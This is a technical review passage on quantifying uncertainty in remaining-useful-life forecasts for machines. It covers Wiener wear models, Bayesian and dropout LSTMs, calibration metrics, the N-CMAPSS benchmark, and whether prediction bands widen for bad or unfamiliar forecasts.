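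*From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026), a paper on electric motors, separates estimating current damage from forecasting future damage. It estimates the fraction of a winding's turns that have short-circuited using a particle filter, which tracks many candidate values and gives more weight to those that fit the latest readings. A separate model forecasts how that fraction will grow.

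Deep networks are harder to fit into the scheme. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou explain that the networks' weights have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't assign them to sources. In 2024 they knew of no application of the five-source scheme to a real case, even with simpler models. For hidden Markov models, they suggest using the training data to learn typical load profiles and the probability of switching between them, then adding an extreme profile to allow for unexpected loads.

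### A worked example of wear

A Wiener process is a simple model in which wear grows at a steady average rate with random fluctuations. Let *D* be the distance from the present wear to the level at which the machine fails, *μ* the mean wear per cycle and *σ* the diffusion, the standard deviation of the random part over one cycle. The RUL is the time until wear first reaches the threshold. It follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

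$$\text{mean} = \frac{D}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{D\sigma^2}{\mu^3}.$$

With a distance of 50, mean wear of 0.5 and diffusion of 1, the mean RUL is 100 cycles and the standard deviation is 20. When the distance falls to 5, the mean is 10 cycles and the standard deviation is about 6.3. The 95% band narrows from 67–145 cycles to 3–27, but the standard deviation grows from 20% to 63% of the mean RUL.

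Near failure, the distribution of remaining useful life is strongly lopsided. A normal band with the same mean and standard deviation would run from −2 to 22 cycles, which includes impossible negative values and misses some late failures. Sankararaman and Goebel call it erroneous to assign remaining useful life a normal distribution, because the wear model should determine the distribution's shape. In a study of a drone's power system under random loads, the distribution had several separate peaks.

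Suppose the operator works the machine harder and mean wear rises to 0.6 per cycle. At a distance of 50, the mean RUL falls to about 83 cycles. A network trained under the old load receives the same readings as before, so it still forecasts 100 cycles with a band of 67–145. About one machine in eight would fail before the lower limit, instead of the intended one in forty.

If the planner knows only that mean wear is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the standard deviation is 31 cycles, and nearly half the variance comes from the unknown load. Knowing the operating schedule would remove that part of the variance. A recurrent network trained on engines whose later use varied this much would include the variation in its data noise, so its bands could be wide enough on average. But without the schedule as an input, it couldn't narrow the band for a particular engine.

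A change of load also makes forecasts harder to judge. If a machine fails after 83 cycles when the forecast was 100, the wear model may be wrong, or the load may have changed. Sankararaman has proposed an "informed evaluation", which gives the algorithm the actual future load before comparing its forecast with the outcome.

Sankararaman and Goebel simulated a component to estimate how much each source of uncertainty matters. The component's health starts near 975 and is multiplied at each step by a constant factor between 0.990 and 0.993, which represents the load. The component fails when its health drops below about 50, which takes roughly 295 steps at the lower factor and 420 at the higher. The load alone explained 92% of the variance in remaining useful life, while uncertainty about the present health explained 2.5%. They attribute 1.5% to the failure threshold by itself and 9.6% when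 its interactions with the other quantities are included. The larger figure is more plausible, since moving the threshold by one standard deviation shifts the failure by about 12 steps.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sankararaman and Goebel chose. The quantity they call load is simply the rate of wear, which poor material could raise just as well as hard use. The example is good evidence that a small uncertainty in the rate can matter more than a sizeable error in the present state, but it can't show how much of the uncertainty in real machines comes from load.

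Real loads are also often too variable to describe with a single constant. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024) notes that some earlier models assumed a fixed profile of future conditions, although real conditions are often random. One study it reviews examined how differences between drivers and in the distances between stations affected wear in subway components.

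### Giving a recurrent network the plan

Recurrent networks can also take future operation as an input. *Remaining useful life prediction for complex systems considering varying future operational conditions* (Zio, 2021) describes an LSTM that receives both the sensor history and the operating conditions in the work plan. A preliminary estimate of remaining useful life determines how much of the plan the network receives. This matters in testing, because a plan that stopped at the true moment of failure would reveal the remaining life that the network is supposed to predict.

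The test used C-MAPSS. N-CMAPSS would be more demanding, since the onset of its faults depends on use.

Xiahou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a Bayesian LSTM with two input channels for machines whose future operation varies. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou find its results promising and note that it gives an uncertainty interval during operation. Their main reservation is its complexity. The model's designers called it "extremely intractable and time-consuming" to optimise.

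A plan helps only if the operator keeps to it. If the schedule might change, a band based on a single plan leaves out that uncertainty. The engineer could instead run the network on several plausible plans and pool the forecasts, as in the example with mean wear of 0.4 or 0.6.

### Putting wear inside the network

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction with Multi-Channel Sensory Data*, Deng, Wu and Jiang used an LSTM to set the mean of an inverse Gaussian distribution for RUL. In training, they also fitted one constant *c*, the ratio of the RUL's mean to its variance. For a Wiener process this ratio is *μ*²/*σ*², or 0.25 in the example above.

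They simulated 12,000 machines with mean wear of 1 per cycle, a diffusion of 4 and a threshold of 150, for which the correct ratio is 0.0625. Training alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting *c*. After 10,000 iterations the ratio was 0.0683, which makes the standard deviations about 4% too small. This is a good result, but the test was easy because the simulated machines followed the process that the model assumes.

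However, the method is of little use as a warning. The variance always equals the mean divided by *c*, so two machines with the same forecast get the same band, and a wide band means only that failure is a long way off. The same is true of any Wiener model with one set of parameters for the whole fleet. For the width to add anything to the forecast, the engineer must also estimate something that differs between machines, such as the error in the current wear or the range of likely loads. A fixed *c* also becomes wrong when the load changes. If mean wear rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the correct value of *c* rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

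Bai and colleagues add physical knowledge to a Bayesian LSTM in two places. A particle filter infers the machine's hidden state, which the network receives along with the usual features, and a loss term steers training towards agreement with general physical knowledge. On run-to-failure data from planetary gearboxes and bearings, they report more accurate forecasts and lower uncertainty. But lower uncertainty helps only if the narrower bands still contain the true remaining useful life as often as they should. Sankararaman and Goebel warn against arbitrarily reducing its variance.

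A network could also separate wear from the effects of operating conditions. *A Multi-head Attention Fusion Network for Industrial Prognostics under Discrete Operational Conditions* (2026) treats each sensor signal as the sum of a smooth, irreversible wear trend, shifts due to operating conditions, and noise. The network forecasts future sensor readings as well as the RUL.

In *Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Belaunzaran, Nappa and colleagues deal with healthy engines, for which capped labels produce falsely narrow bands. While an engine appears healthy, their forecast comes mainly from a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of lifetimes, fitted to the training engines. If an engine has survived *t*₀ cycles, its chance of lasting another *x* is

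$$S(x|t_0) = \exp\left[\left(\frac{t_0}{\lambda}\right)^k - \left(\frac{t_0+x}{\lambda}\right)^k\right].$$

With *λ* at 225 and *k* at 4, an engine that has survived 100 cycles has an 85% chance of lasting another 50 and a 56% chance of lasting another 100. As signs of wear appear, the program gradually shifts the weight to the dropout network for worn engines. The bands are therefore wide at first and become narrower as the engine wears. Belaunzaran and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is a heuristic and not a formal probability.

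The healthy-phase band relies on variation across a fleet, which Sankararaman and Goebel would exclude. Using that variation seems reasonable here, since a healthy engine's readings contain little information about when it will fail.

### Mixed faults and uncertain thresholds

A wear model can also be wrong about the kind of wear. Salinas-Camus and colleagues trained three models on FD001 and tested them on held-out engines from FD001 and on engines from FD003, which adds a second fault type. Their hidden semi-Markov model represents wear as seven stages and adjusts its timing when an engine passes through a stage faster or slower than expected. Their particle filter starts from wear curves fitted to the most similar training engines and extends them to a failure threshold. The LSTM uses Monte Carlo dropout and has no explicit model of wear. All three gave nominal 95% bands:

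| Model | RMSE, FD001 (cycles) | RMSE, FD003 (cycles) | Coverage, FD001 | Coverage, FD003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden semi-Markov model | 34.5 | 81.9 | 97% | 82% |
| LSTM with dropout | 38.1 | 94.3 | 33% | 26% |
| Particle filter | 24.1 | 109.5 | 17% | 8% |

The particle filter was the most accurate model on the familiar fault and the least accurate when there were two faults. Its bands were far too narrow even on FD001, partly because the researchers had chosen its noise settings for accuracy. The semi-Markov model kept the best coverage, but Salinas-Camus and colleagues consider its bands too wide to inform a decision. The comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage, since it had only one sensor and windows of three cycles. Even so, an explicit wear model clearly does not by itself prevent unreliable forecasts when the wear takes a new form.

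Wear models don't necessarily need fewer records either. When each model trained on just two engines, the RMSE on the familiar fault was 39 cycles for the semi-Markov model, 60 for the LSTM and 132 for the particle filter.

Uncertainty about the failure threshold matters most near failure. In the Wiener example, suppose the engineer's estimate of the threshold has a standard deviation of 3 units. At a distance of 50 units from the threshold, this uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the RUL from 20 cycles to 20.9. At a distance of 5 units, the standard deviation rises from 6.3 cycles to about 8.7, an increase of more than a third.

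Nemani and colleagues could take their vibration limit for bearings from an industrial standard, but many machines have no such limit. A C-MAPSS engine fails when the smallest of several operating margins reaches zero, so a sensor's reading at failure may depend on which margin reached zero. An LSTM trained directly on RUL labels needs no limit, because its training records include the moment of failure.

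## Do wide bands coincide with large errors?

A planner who inspects the engines with the widest bands assumes that those engines have the worst forecasts. Researchers can check this on simulated engines because they know when each one fails, but few have done so. The most thorough check is the 2023 benchmark by Basora and colleagues, who compared Bayesian networks with simpler methods on N-CMAPSS. Which method looked best depended on how they measured the quality of a band.

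### Calibration error and likelihood

A forecast distribution supplies an RUL for every probability: one value that the true RUL should fall below 25% of the time, another for 50%, and so on. Calibration error compares each stated probability *p*ⱼ with the observed frequency *p̂*ⱼ, over *m* levels:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j-\hat p_j)^2}.$$

If true values fall below the predicted 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in 20%, 50% and 85% of cases, the calibration error is about 0.065, where zero is perfect. Like overall coverage, this error can look good even when the bands are too narrow for one kind of engine.

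Basora and colleagues measure sharpness, in cycles, as the square root of the average predicted variance. If the variances are right, this figure equals the RMSE. A lower figure is not automatically better. Kefalas, van Stein and colleagues (2022), in *An End-to-End Pipeline for Uncertainty Quantification and Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, tuned a Bayesian network on C-MAPSS to minimise both its error and its predicted uncertainty, and found that the two goals conflicted. Some settings can give accurate forecasts with wide bands, and others can give inaccurate forecasts with narrow bands. Tuning of this kind can favour a narrow band even when the band is wrong.

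The negative log-likelihood scores the forecast and the band's width together, using the same formula that trains a variance-output network. For a forecast that is off by 10 cycles, a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10 raises the score by only 0.3, while one of 2 raises it by more than 10. If one forecast in twenty had a band that narrow, the average score would rise by about 0.5. Basora and colleagues warn that ranking methods on this measure alone favours those with overly wide bands.

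### Ranking forecasts by their width

Rank correlation measures more directly what the planner wants to know, which is whether wide bands coincide with large errors. Researchers rank the forecasts once by band width and once by size of error, then correlate the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) explains that even perfect bands don't give a rank correlation of 1 between band width and error size, because a forecast with a wide band can still land close to the truth. In a fleet where half the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 cycles and half have 15, correct bands and normally distributed errors give a rank correlation of about 0.51. If the standard deviations are 8 and 12, the correlation is only 0.22.

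A published correlation therefore means little without the value that correct bands would have produced. *FFR* (2026), which proposes a new way to train regression networks, reports an average correlation of 0.33 for Monte Carlo dropout on four synthetic tasks with non-recurrent networks. That could be a poor result or close to the best possible. The experiment also used only ten dropout passes, which adds random variation to the band widths and tends to lower the correlation.

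Another approach is to remove the forecast with the widest band, recalculate the RMSE for the rest, and repeat. This resembles what a planner would do by sending the least certain engines for inspection and relying on the other forecasts. Here are six invented engines:

| Engine | Predicted standard deviation (cycles) | Actual error (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
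| D | 10 | 12 |
| E | 14 | 9 |
| F | 18 | 25 |

The rank correlation is 0.77. The second column below shows the RMSE after removing F, then E, and so on. The third shows the RMSE to expect if the standard deviations are right, which is the root mean square of the remaining standard deviations. The fourth shows the RMSE after removing the largest actual errors first, and the last shows it after swapping the widths of A and F so that the worst forecast has the narrowest band.

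| Forecasts left | Actual RMSE | Expected RMSE | Lowest possible RMSE | RMSE after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 25.0 |

The actual RMSE falls as the uncertain forecasts are removed, except for a small rise when C is removed, because C's forecast was accurate despite its medium-width band. After the swap, every removal raises the RMSE of the remaining forecasts.

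Some researchers score a method by its distance from the lowest possible curve, as *ImmuVis* (2026) does for medical images. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (2022) argues that this curve is the wrong reference because it assumes an unsuitable distribution of errors and ignores the size of the predicted uncertainties. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) describes a fairer reference curve, made by drawing artificial errors from each forecast's stated uncertainty. The expected RMSE in the table serves the same purpose.

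Multiplying every width by ten would leave the actual curve unchanged, because the forecasts would still be removed in the same order. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) concludes that a steadily falling curve justifies using the widths to identify doubtful forecasts, even if the widths are poorly calibrated. A planner could then use the widths to choose engines for inspection, but could not rely on the lower limit of a band as a safe date for repair.

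### Six methods on one network

Basora and colleagues used 54 engines from five subsets of N-CMAPSS, D1 to D5, with 33 for development and 21 for testing. All six methods used the same convolutional network, which has about 187,000 weights and reads 18 inputs over five minutes of flight. This network is not recurrent, so the results apply to LSTMs only to the extent that the uncertainty method matters more than the type of network.

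Every version output a mean and a variance. One was a plain variance-output network, one used Monte Carlo dropout, and one was an ensemble of five variance-output networks. The other three were variational Bayesian networks. Two of them used Flipout and the local reparameterisation trick to reduce the noise in training. The third, a radial network, draws its weights in a way that keeps them from straying far from their means. (Basora and colleagues say that the local reparameterisation trick isn't valid for convolutional layers, so its results here need some caution.)

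Basora and colleagues compared dropout with other methods more fairly than Nemani and colleagues did in their bearing study. They ran 60 tuning trials for each separately trained method, settled on a dropout rate of 24%, and included data noise in the dropout bands. However, they tuned on windows drawn at random from the same 33 engines as the training windows, which favours settings that suit engines already in the training data.

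| Method | RMSE (cycles) | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Sharpness (cycles) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 8.2 | 2.37 | 0.063 | 10.7 | about 7 |
| Dropout | 8.5 | 2.40 | 0.071 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Variance output | 8.3 | 2.52 | 0.049 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Radial Bayesian | 8.6 | 3.18 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| Bayesian, local reparameterisation | 8.6 | 4.55 | 0.076 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
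| Bayesian, Flipout | 8.2 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 8.6 | 20.6 |

The methods hardly differed in accuracy. The ensemble and dropout had the best likelihoods, but their sharpness values were almost a third larger than their RMSEs, so their bands were generally too wide. The plain variance-output network had the lowest calibration error and trained fastest.

Flipout's sharpness nearly matches its RMSE, but its calibration and likelihood are the worst of the six. Its bands must have been far too narrow for some engines and too wide for others. Much of this poor performance came from one engine in D3, for which the Bayesian networks gave bands that were too narrow. Basora and colleagues suggest that an engine in the training set had similar-looking wear but lasted a different number of cycles, so a familiar wear pattern can apparently lead these networks to put narrow bands around wrong forecasts.

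Bands of a single fixed width provide a useful comparison, since they can't warn of anything. If someone chose that width with hindsight to match an RMSE of 8.2 cycles, the negative log-likelihood would be about 2.6, or 3.5 if the formula includes the constant term of the normal density. With or without the constant, the ensemble, dropout and the variance-output network did better than fixed bands, while the Bayesian networks with Flipout and local reparameterisation did clearly worse. (The verdict on the radial network depends on the constant.)

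Basora and colleagues also plotted the RMSE of the forecasts that remained as they raised the required confidence. The RMSE fell for all six methods, with no significant difference among them. This is the best direct evidence that wide RUL bands tend to accompany large errors. But it gives little support for choosing Bayesian networks, because the variance-output network, which doesn't model uncertainty about its weights, separated accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones about as well as they did.

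The split between the two kinds of uncertainty helps explain this. For the two engines that Basora and colleagues plotted, data noise made up most of the uncertainty, especially in the Bayesian networks. A variance-output network estimates data noise without Bayesian methods, so those methods could add little.

### Hard engines and unfamiliar ones

Averages over the six methods give a less reassuring picture of the five subsets:

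| Subset | RMSE (cycles) | Sharpness (cycles) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 0.061 |
| D2 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 0.138 |
| D3 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.132 |
| D4 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 0.034 |
| D5 | 5.8 | 8.9 | 0.076 |

D4, the only subset in which the fan wears out, had the largest errors, the widest bands and the best calibration. Its errors were also the largest in the training data, so the networks had learned that this kind of wear is hard to forecast. A planner would have been right to distrust the D4 forecasts because of their wide bands.

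Among the other four subsets, D2 and D3 had larger errors than D1 and D5 but narrower bands. Across all five, the rank correlation between RMSE and sharpness is zero. Five averages are too few to establish a pattern, and D1 and D5 are nearly tied on sharpness, but the results suggest that one difficult fault type may account for much of the falling error curve.

The benchmark's most worrying result comes from three test engines, one in D2 and two in D3, whose wear went beyond the range of the training engines. Two of the three had RMSEs among the highest in the test set, and calibration for these engines was among the worst, particularly with the Bayesian and variance-output networks. Yet every method gave the three engines slightly less uncertainty than the rest. If the comparison group included the D4 engines, their wide bands would have raised its average, so the result may not mean that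 unfamiliar wear narrows a band. It does show that the bands failed to widen when a warning was most needed, perhaps because training does not force plausible networks to make different forecasts for unfamiliar wear.

A fourth engine, in D4, also went beyond the training range and did have wide bands. But the other D4 engines also had wide bands, so the width probably reflected the fault type rather than the unfamiliar wear.

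The amount of training data didn't predict the quality of the bands either. Short flights supplied about 10% of the training windows and long flights 62%, yet the Bayesian and variance-output networks were very well calibrated on engines that flew short routes and far too confident on those that flew long ones. Dropout and the ensemble produced bands that were too wide on short routes. Each engine flew only one class of route, and the fault types were unevenly spread among the classes, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of flight length.

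### What studies of recurrent networks report

Researchers who use recurrent networks seldom compare band width with error. Sharma's work on a bidirectional LSTM is typical. The model's 95% bands had close to the stated coverage on C-MAPSS, but they included only data noise. Sharma reports that high uncertainty typically went with ambiguous wear or unusual engines, but gives no figures relating band width to error.

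The published averages are also hard to reconcile with that coverage. On FD001, the mean predicted standard deviation was 8.4 cycles, while the RMSE was 16.2. If every band had the average width and the errors were normal, only about 69% of true values would fall inside. The gap is similar on the other three subsets. Coverage near 95% would require either extremely wide bands on a minority of forecasts, the worst ones, or errors bunched just inside the limits. The missing comparison matters because the widths would be very informative in the first case.

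Nguyen, Al Masry and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation on the capacity of deep learning to handle uncertainties*, trained LSTMs and GRUs on simulated wear at three levels of variability. In one set of tests, an LSTM's RMSE rose from 4.6 to 20.1 time units between the lowest and highest levels, while coverage fell only from 98% to 93%, so the bands must have widened several times over. This is good evidence that a recurrent network can learn how noisy a fleet is. But Nguyen and colleagues trained on each level separately, so the test doesn't show whether a single network gives wider bands to its worst forecasts.

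The newest work also does not test whether wide bands coincide with large errors. Park and colleagues drew nominal 95% bands for their GRU but scored only its forecasts. On a scale where a bearing's whole life equals 1, the RMSE ranged from 0.037 for the easiest of 11 test bearings to 0.333 for the hardest. Because the errors differed ninefold, listing each bearing's average band width would have given a good indication of whether the bands were wider for the difficult bearings. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026) measures coverage and average width, but separately.

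*Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) used an LSTM to predict how a machine will perform and how likely it is to fail. The average predicted probability of failure in a window was 6.0%, and the observed rate was 6.5%. A model that assigned 6.5% to every window would match the observed rate better but would be useless as a warning. The paper describes its lifetime calibration as not yet robust.

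One study from outside maintenance looks at band width and error together in a model with LSTM layers. *Role-Aware Conditional Inference for Spatiotemporal Ecosystem Carbon Flux Prediction* (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes to forecast gas emissions from ecosystems. In its plots, the bands widen around sharp emission peaks and other periods that the model fits badly. Plots are weak evidence, though, and the forecasts are also largest at the peaks, which matters because Verdoja and Kyrki found that the spread between dropout passes can grow with forecast size alone.

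The calculations needed to test whether wide bands coincide with large errors are not difficult. In battery research, *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* includes rank correlations and error curves among its checks, but it applies them to random forests and non-recurrent networks.

### How age alone can produce the pattern

When researchers pool forecasts from all stages of an engine's life, bands that merely narrow with age can also produce a falling error curve. In the tests by Basora and colleagues, both error and uncertainty generally declined as engines aged. Many researchers consider this desirable. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) states that models should become more certain as the end of life approaches and that performance measures should account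 for this. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022) also says that bands should be shorter for engines close to failure, because they are easier to forecast.

Sharma's results on FD001 indicate how strong the effect can be. The RMSE was 5.1 cycles for engines with up to 30 cycles left, 12.9 for those with 30 to 80, and 19.0 for those with more than 80. Suppose a third of the engines are in each stage, the errors are normal, and a lookup table sets each engine's band width from the standard deviation of the errors in its stage. Removing the third of engines with the widest bands then lowers the RMSE from 13.6 to 9.8 cycles, and removing the next third lowers it to 5.1.

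The rank correlation is about 0.49, well above the 0.33 that *FFR* reports for dropout. Yet the lookup table gives good and bad forecasts the same band if they are made at the same stage of life. Some of the fall that Basora and colleagues found probably has the same cause, but they did not plot the curve separately for each stage, so we don't know how much.

Two D4 engines in the benchmark broke the general pattern, with errors that peaked about 60% of the way through their lives. The ensemble's average uncertainty began to rise at around 70%, mostly because of these engines. The bands therefore responded to something other than age, but they began to widen after the errors had peaked, which is late for a warning.

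In the two engines that Basora and colleagues plotted, data noise fell steadily as the engines aged, while model uncertainty stayed closer to constant. If that holds generally, age inflates the apparent usefulness of the total band much more than that of model uncertainty, its Bayesian part. A rank correlation between model uncertainty alone and the error would be a cleaner test of the Bayesian claim, and it would match the warning that proponents have in mind.

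The bands can also narrow too quickly. Near the end of life, the calibration error and negative log-likelihood of the Bayesian networks rose sharply, which suggests that their uncertainty fell faster than their errors. In the 2025 journal version, Basora and colleagues call this miscalibration anomalous. For one bearing in the study by Park and colleagues, the errors instead grew as failure approached, so a band that simply narrowed with age would give false reassurance.

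### Checking within a narrow range of RUL

To remove the effect of age, researchers can compare engines with similar forecasts:

1. Take one forecast from each test engine, at a random moment in its life.
2. Group the engines by forecast RUL, for example 0–20 cycles, 20–40 and so on.
3. Within each group, calculate the rank correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error.
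4. Average the correlations, giving larger groups more weight.
5. Replace the real errors with random draws from each engine's own forecast distribution and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. This gives the correlation to expect from correct bands.
6. Shuffle the real widths within each group and repeat again. This gives the range of results that chance alone would produce.

Forecasts should be grouped by predicted remaining useful life (RUL), not true RUL. Suppose band width depends only on the forecast and grows with it, and two engines each have 50 cycles left. A forecast of 80 would have a wide band and a forecast of 20 a narrow one, although both are off by 30 cycles. In a group based on true RUL, the bands would therefore look informative if the overestimates happened to be larger than the underestimates, and misleading if they were smaller.

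A planner needs to know whether the wider bands *within* a group belong to the worse forecasts, and comparing averages between groups doesn't show this. *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025), which forecasts how long people will live from photographs, grouped its cases by remaining lifespan and compared the predicted errors with the true ones. They agreed well in most groups. This is a useful check of calibration at each stage, but the lookup table would pass it too.

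This requires a good number of engines. When there is no real relation, a rank correlation from *n* independent forecasts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

With the 21 test engines in the N-CMAPSS benchmark, the correlation between band width and error size has a standard error of about 0.22 when the two are unrelated. If the standard deviations within a group are either 8 or 12 cycles, even correct bands give a correlation of only 0.22, so a test on 21 engines could not reliably distinguish good bands from useless ones. The benchmark's 144,015 test windows come from the same 21 engines, so they don't solve the problem. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22 needs about 160 engines.

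The older C-MAPSS data sets FD002 and FD004 each have about 250 test engines, which is enough for researchers to run this check on an existing Bayesian LSTM without simulating anything new. Data from real machines are much scarcer. The milling-machine tests by Karlsson and colleagues ended in only three failures.

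## Do the bands widen when a machine behaves in a new way?

Testing an LSTM on FD002 or FD004 would show how its bands perform on faults that were in its training data. Machines in service also change in ways that the training data doesn't contain, and that is when a planner most needs a warning. Srinivasan and colleagues write that high model uncertainty "strongly indicates" an input unlike the training data, so nobody should trust the forecast. A planner also needs unfamiliar inputs to produce high uncertainty.

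### What can change

| Change in service | What the sensors show | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New failure mode | Often familiar readings at first | The learned link between readings and RUL no longer holds |
| Heavier load | Readings may leave the training range | Wear is faster than the network expects |
| Dead sensor | A constant value, such as zero | The network receives a false input |
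| Drifting sensor | Plausible but wrong values | A healthy engine may look worn, or the reverse |
| Repair | A sudden return towards healthy readings | Some parts are new and others keep their wear |

Loads, temperatures and duty cycles routinely vary in the field, while laboratory wear tests typically control the stress on a machine. The most consequential limitation of *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026), by its own account, is its assumption that training machines and machines in service come from the same population. Sensor faults are also common, and there is a separate literature on them. *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) describes vehicle sensors that stick at zero and others that occasionally give distorted readings because of the ignition's magnetic field.

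Some of these changes produce readings unlike any in training, others produce familiar readings with a new meaning, and a repair can do both. If a network reads windows of 30 cycles, the first 29 windows after the repair contain a jump that no run-to-failure record includes. After that, every row in the window comes from the repaired engine, whose readings may resemble those of a young engine although most of its parts are old.

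### A ceiling on an LSTM's forecasts

In the straight-line model of RUL, the plausible lines spread further apart without limit as a reading moves away from the training data. An LSTM can't behave like that. Each hidden value is a gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh between −1 and 1, so it also lies between −1 and 1. If the output layer is linear, with weights *w*ⱼ and bias *b*, then

$$\hat y = b + \sum_j w_j h_j, \qquad |\hat y| \le |b| + \sum_j |w_j|,$$

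however extreme the sensor readings. The one-sensor network described earlier, a simpler recurrent network with the same limits on its state, has an output weight of −100 and a bias of 130. All its forecasts lie between 30 and 230 cycles.

The same limit applies to each draw of the weights in a Bayesian version, so the spread between draws has a ceiling too:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(|b| + \sum_j |w_j|\Big)^2\Big].$$

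The right-hand side doesn't contain the readings. (If the network also outputs the logarithm of the variance through a linear layer, its estimate of data noise has a ceiling for the same reason.)

Suppose the one-sensor network's input weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its other weights are fixed. At a scaled reading of 0.6, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.8 cycles. At a reading of 3, the forecast drops to about 30 cycles and the standard deviation to 0.3. The band narrows at the larger reading because tanh is almost flat there, so every draw of the weight gives nearly the same state.

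The band can still be wide under a ceiling. If the output weight also has a standard deviation of 10, the total rises from 7 cycles at the first reading to 10 at the second, and stays there for any larger reading. If the data leave both signs of the input weight equally likely, an extreme reading sends the state to −1 in half the draws and to 1 in the other half. The forecasts are then 30 and 230 cycles, with a standard deviation of 100.

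A dead sensor can easily push a network to these extremes. If a temperature normally reads 640 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of zero becomes −1,280 after scaling. Dropout on the inputs offers some protection. At a dropout rate of 25%, a quarter of the passes drop the dead sensor for the whole window. If those passes forecast about 70 cycles and the rest about 30, their standard deviation is 17 cycles, which could well raise an alarm. Bayes by Backprop perturbs the sensor's weights but never removes the sensor, and a dropout network with masks only in its final layers doesn't remove it either.

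### Too little doubt between familiar conditions

An unfamiliar machine can have readings that fall between those in the training data. For example, a network trained on lightly and heavily loaded engines might have to forecast for a moderately loaded one, and common Bayesian approximations can be too confident there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

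With dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of the forecast is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where *aᵢ*(*x*) is the input to unit *i* and ψ is the ReLU function. Each squared term curves upwards or is flat, and so does their sum. The variance between two points therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two points. If the standard deviation is 3 cycles at both the light and the heavy load, it is at most 3 cycles anywhere on the line between them. The formula has no terms for correlations between weights, because dropout treats the units as independent. In an exact posterior, such correlations can cancel uncertainty near the data and leave it high in the gap.

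For independent normal weights, as in Bayes by Backprop, Foong and colleagues proved a slightly looser limit that applies along certain lines, including those through the origin. The variance at a point closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. In the same example, this limits the standard deviation to 4.2 cycles. A better prior or longer training can't remove either limit. When Foong and colleagues sampled the posterior of such a network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the uncertainty was markedly larger in the gap, so the limits come from the approximations and not the network.

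The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, but they can still have the same problem. Foong and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough to represent practically any pattern of variance. In their experiments, however, training still produced standard deviations that were often ten times too small in the gaps between clusters of data, and adding layers didn't help. When they started from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. By contrast, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a three-layer network with independent normal weights, after a search for the right balance between prior and data, did show substantial uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

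Foong and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was useful, on data about the condition of a ship's gas turbine. Each network began with five random examples and then received, one at a time, the 50 examples with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the RMSE on a scale where always forecasting the average scores about 1:

| Method | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
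| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Variational inference, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Variational inference, three hidden layers | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Selecting examples by the one-layer networks' uncertainty missed whole clusters of unfamiliar examples and kept adding more of the same kind. A planner who sends inspectors to the machines with the widest bands relies on the same kind of ranking. The proofs don't cover LSTMs, which reuse their weights at every step, but an LSTM trained with the same objective has no obvious protection from the failure that Foong and colleagues saw in deeper networks.

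### Tests on new faults and changed conditions

Early tests of uncertainty under changed conditions mostly concerned classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison, which included an LSTM. Forecasting remaining useful life (RUL) is a different task because the network has to predict a number and the width of the band around it instead of choosing a category.

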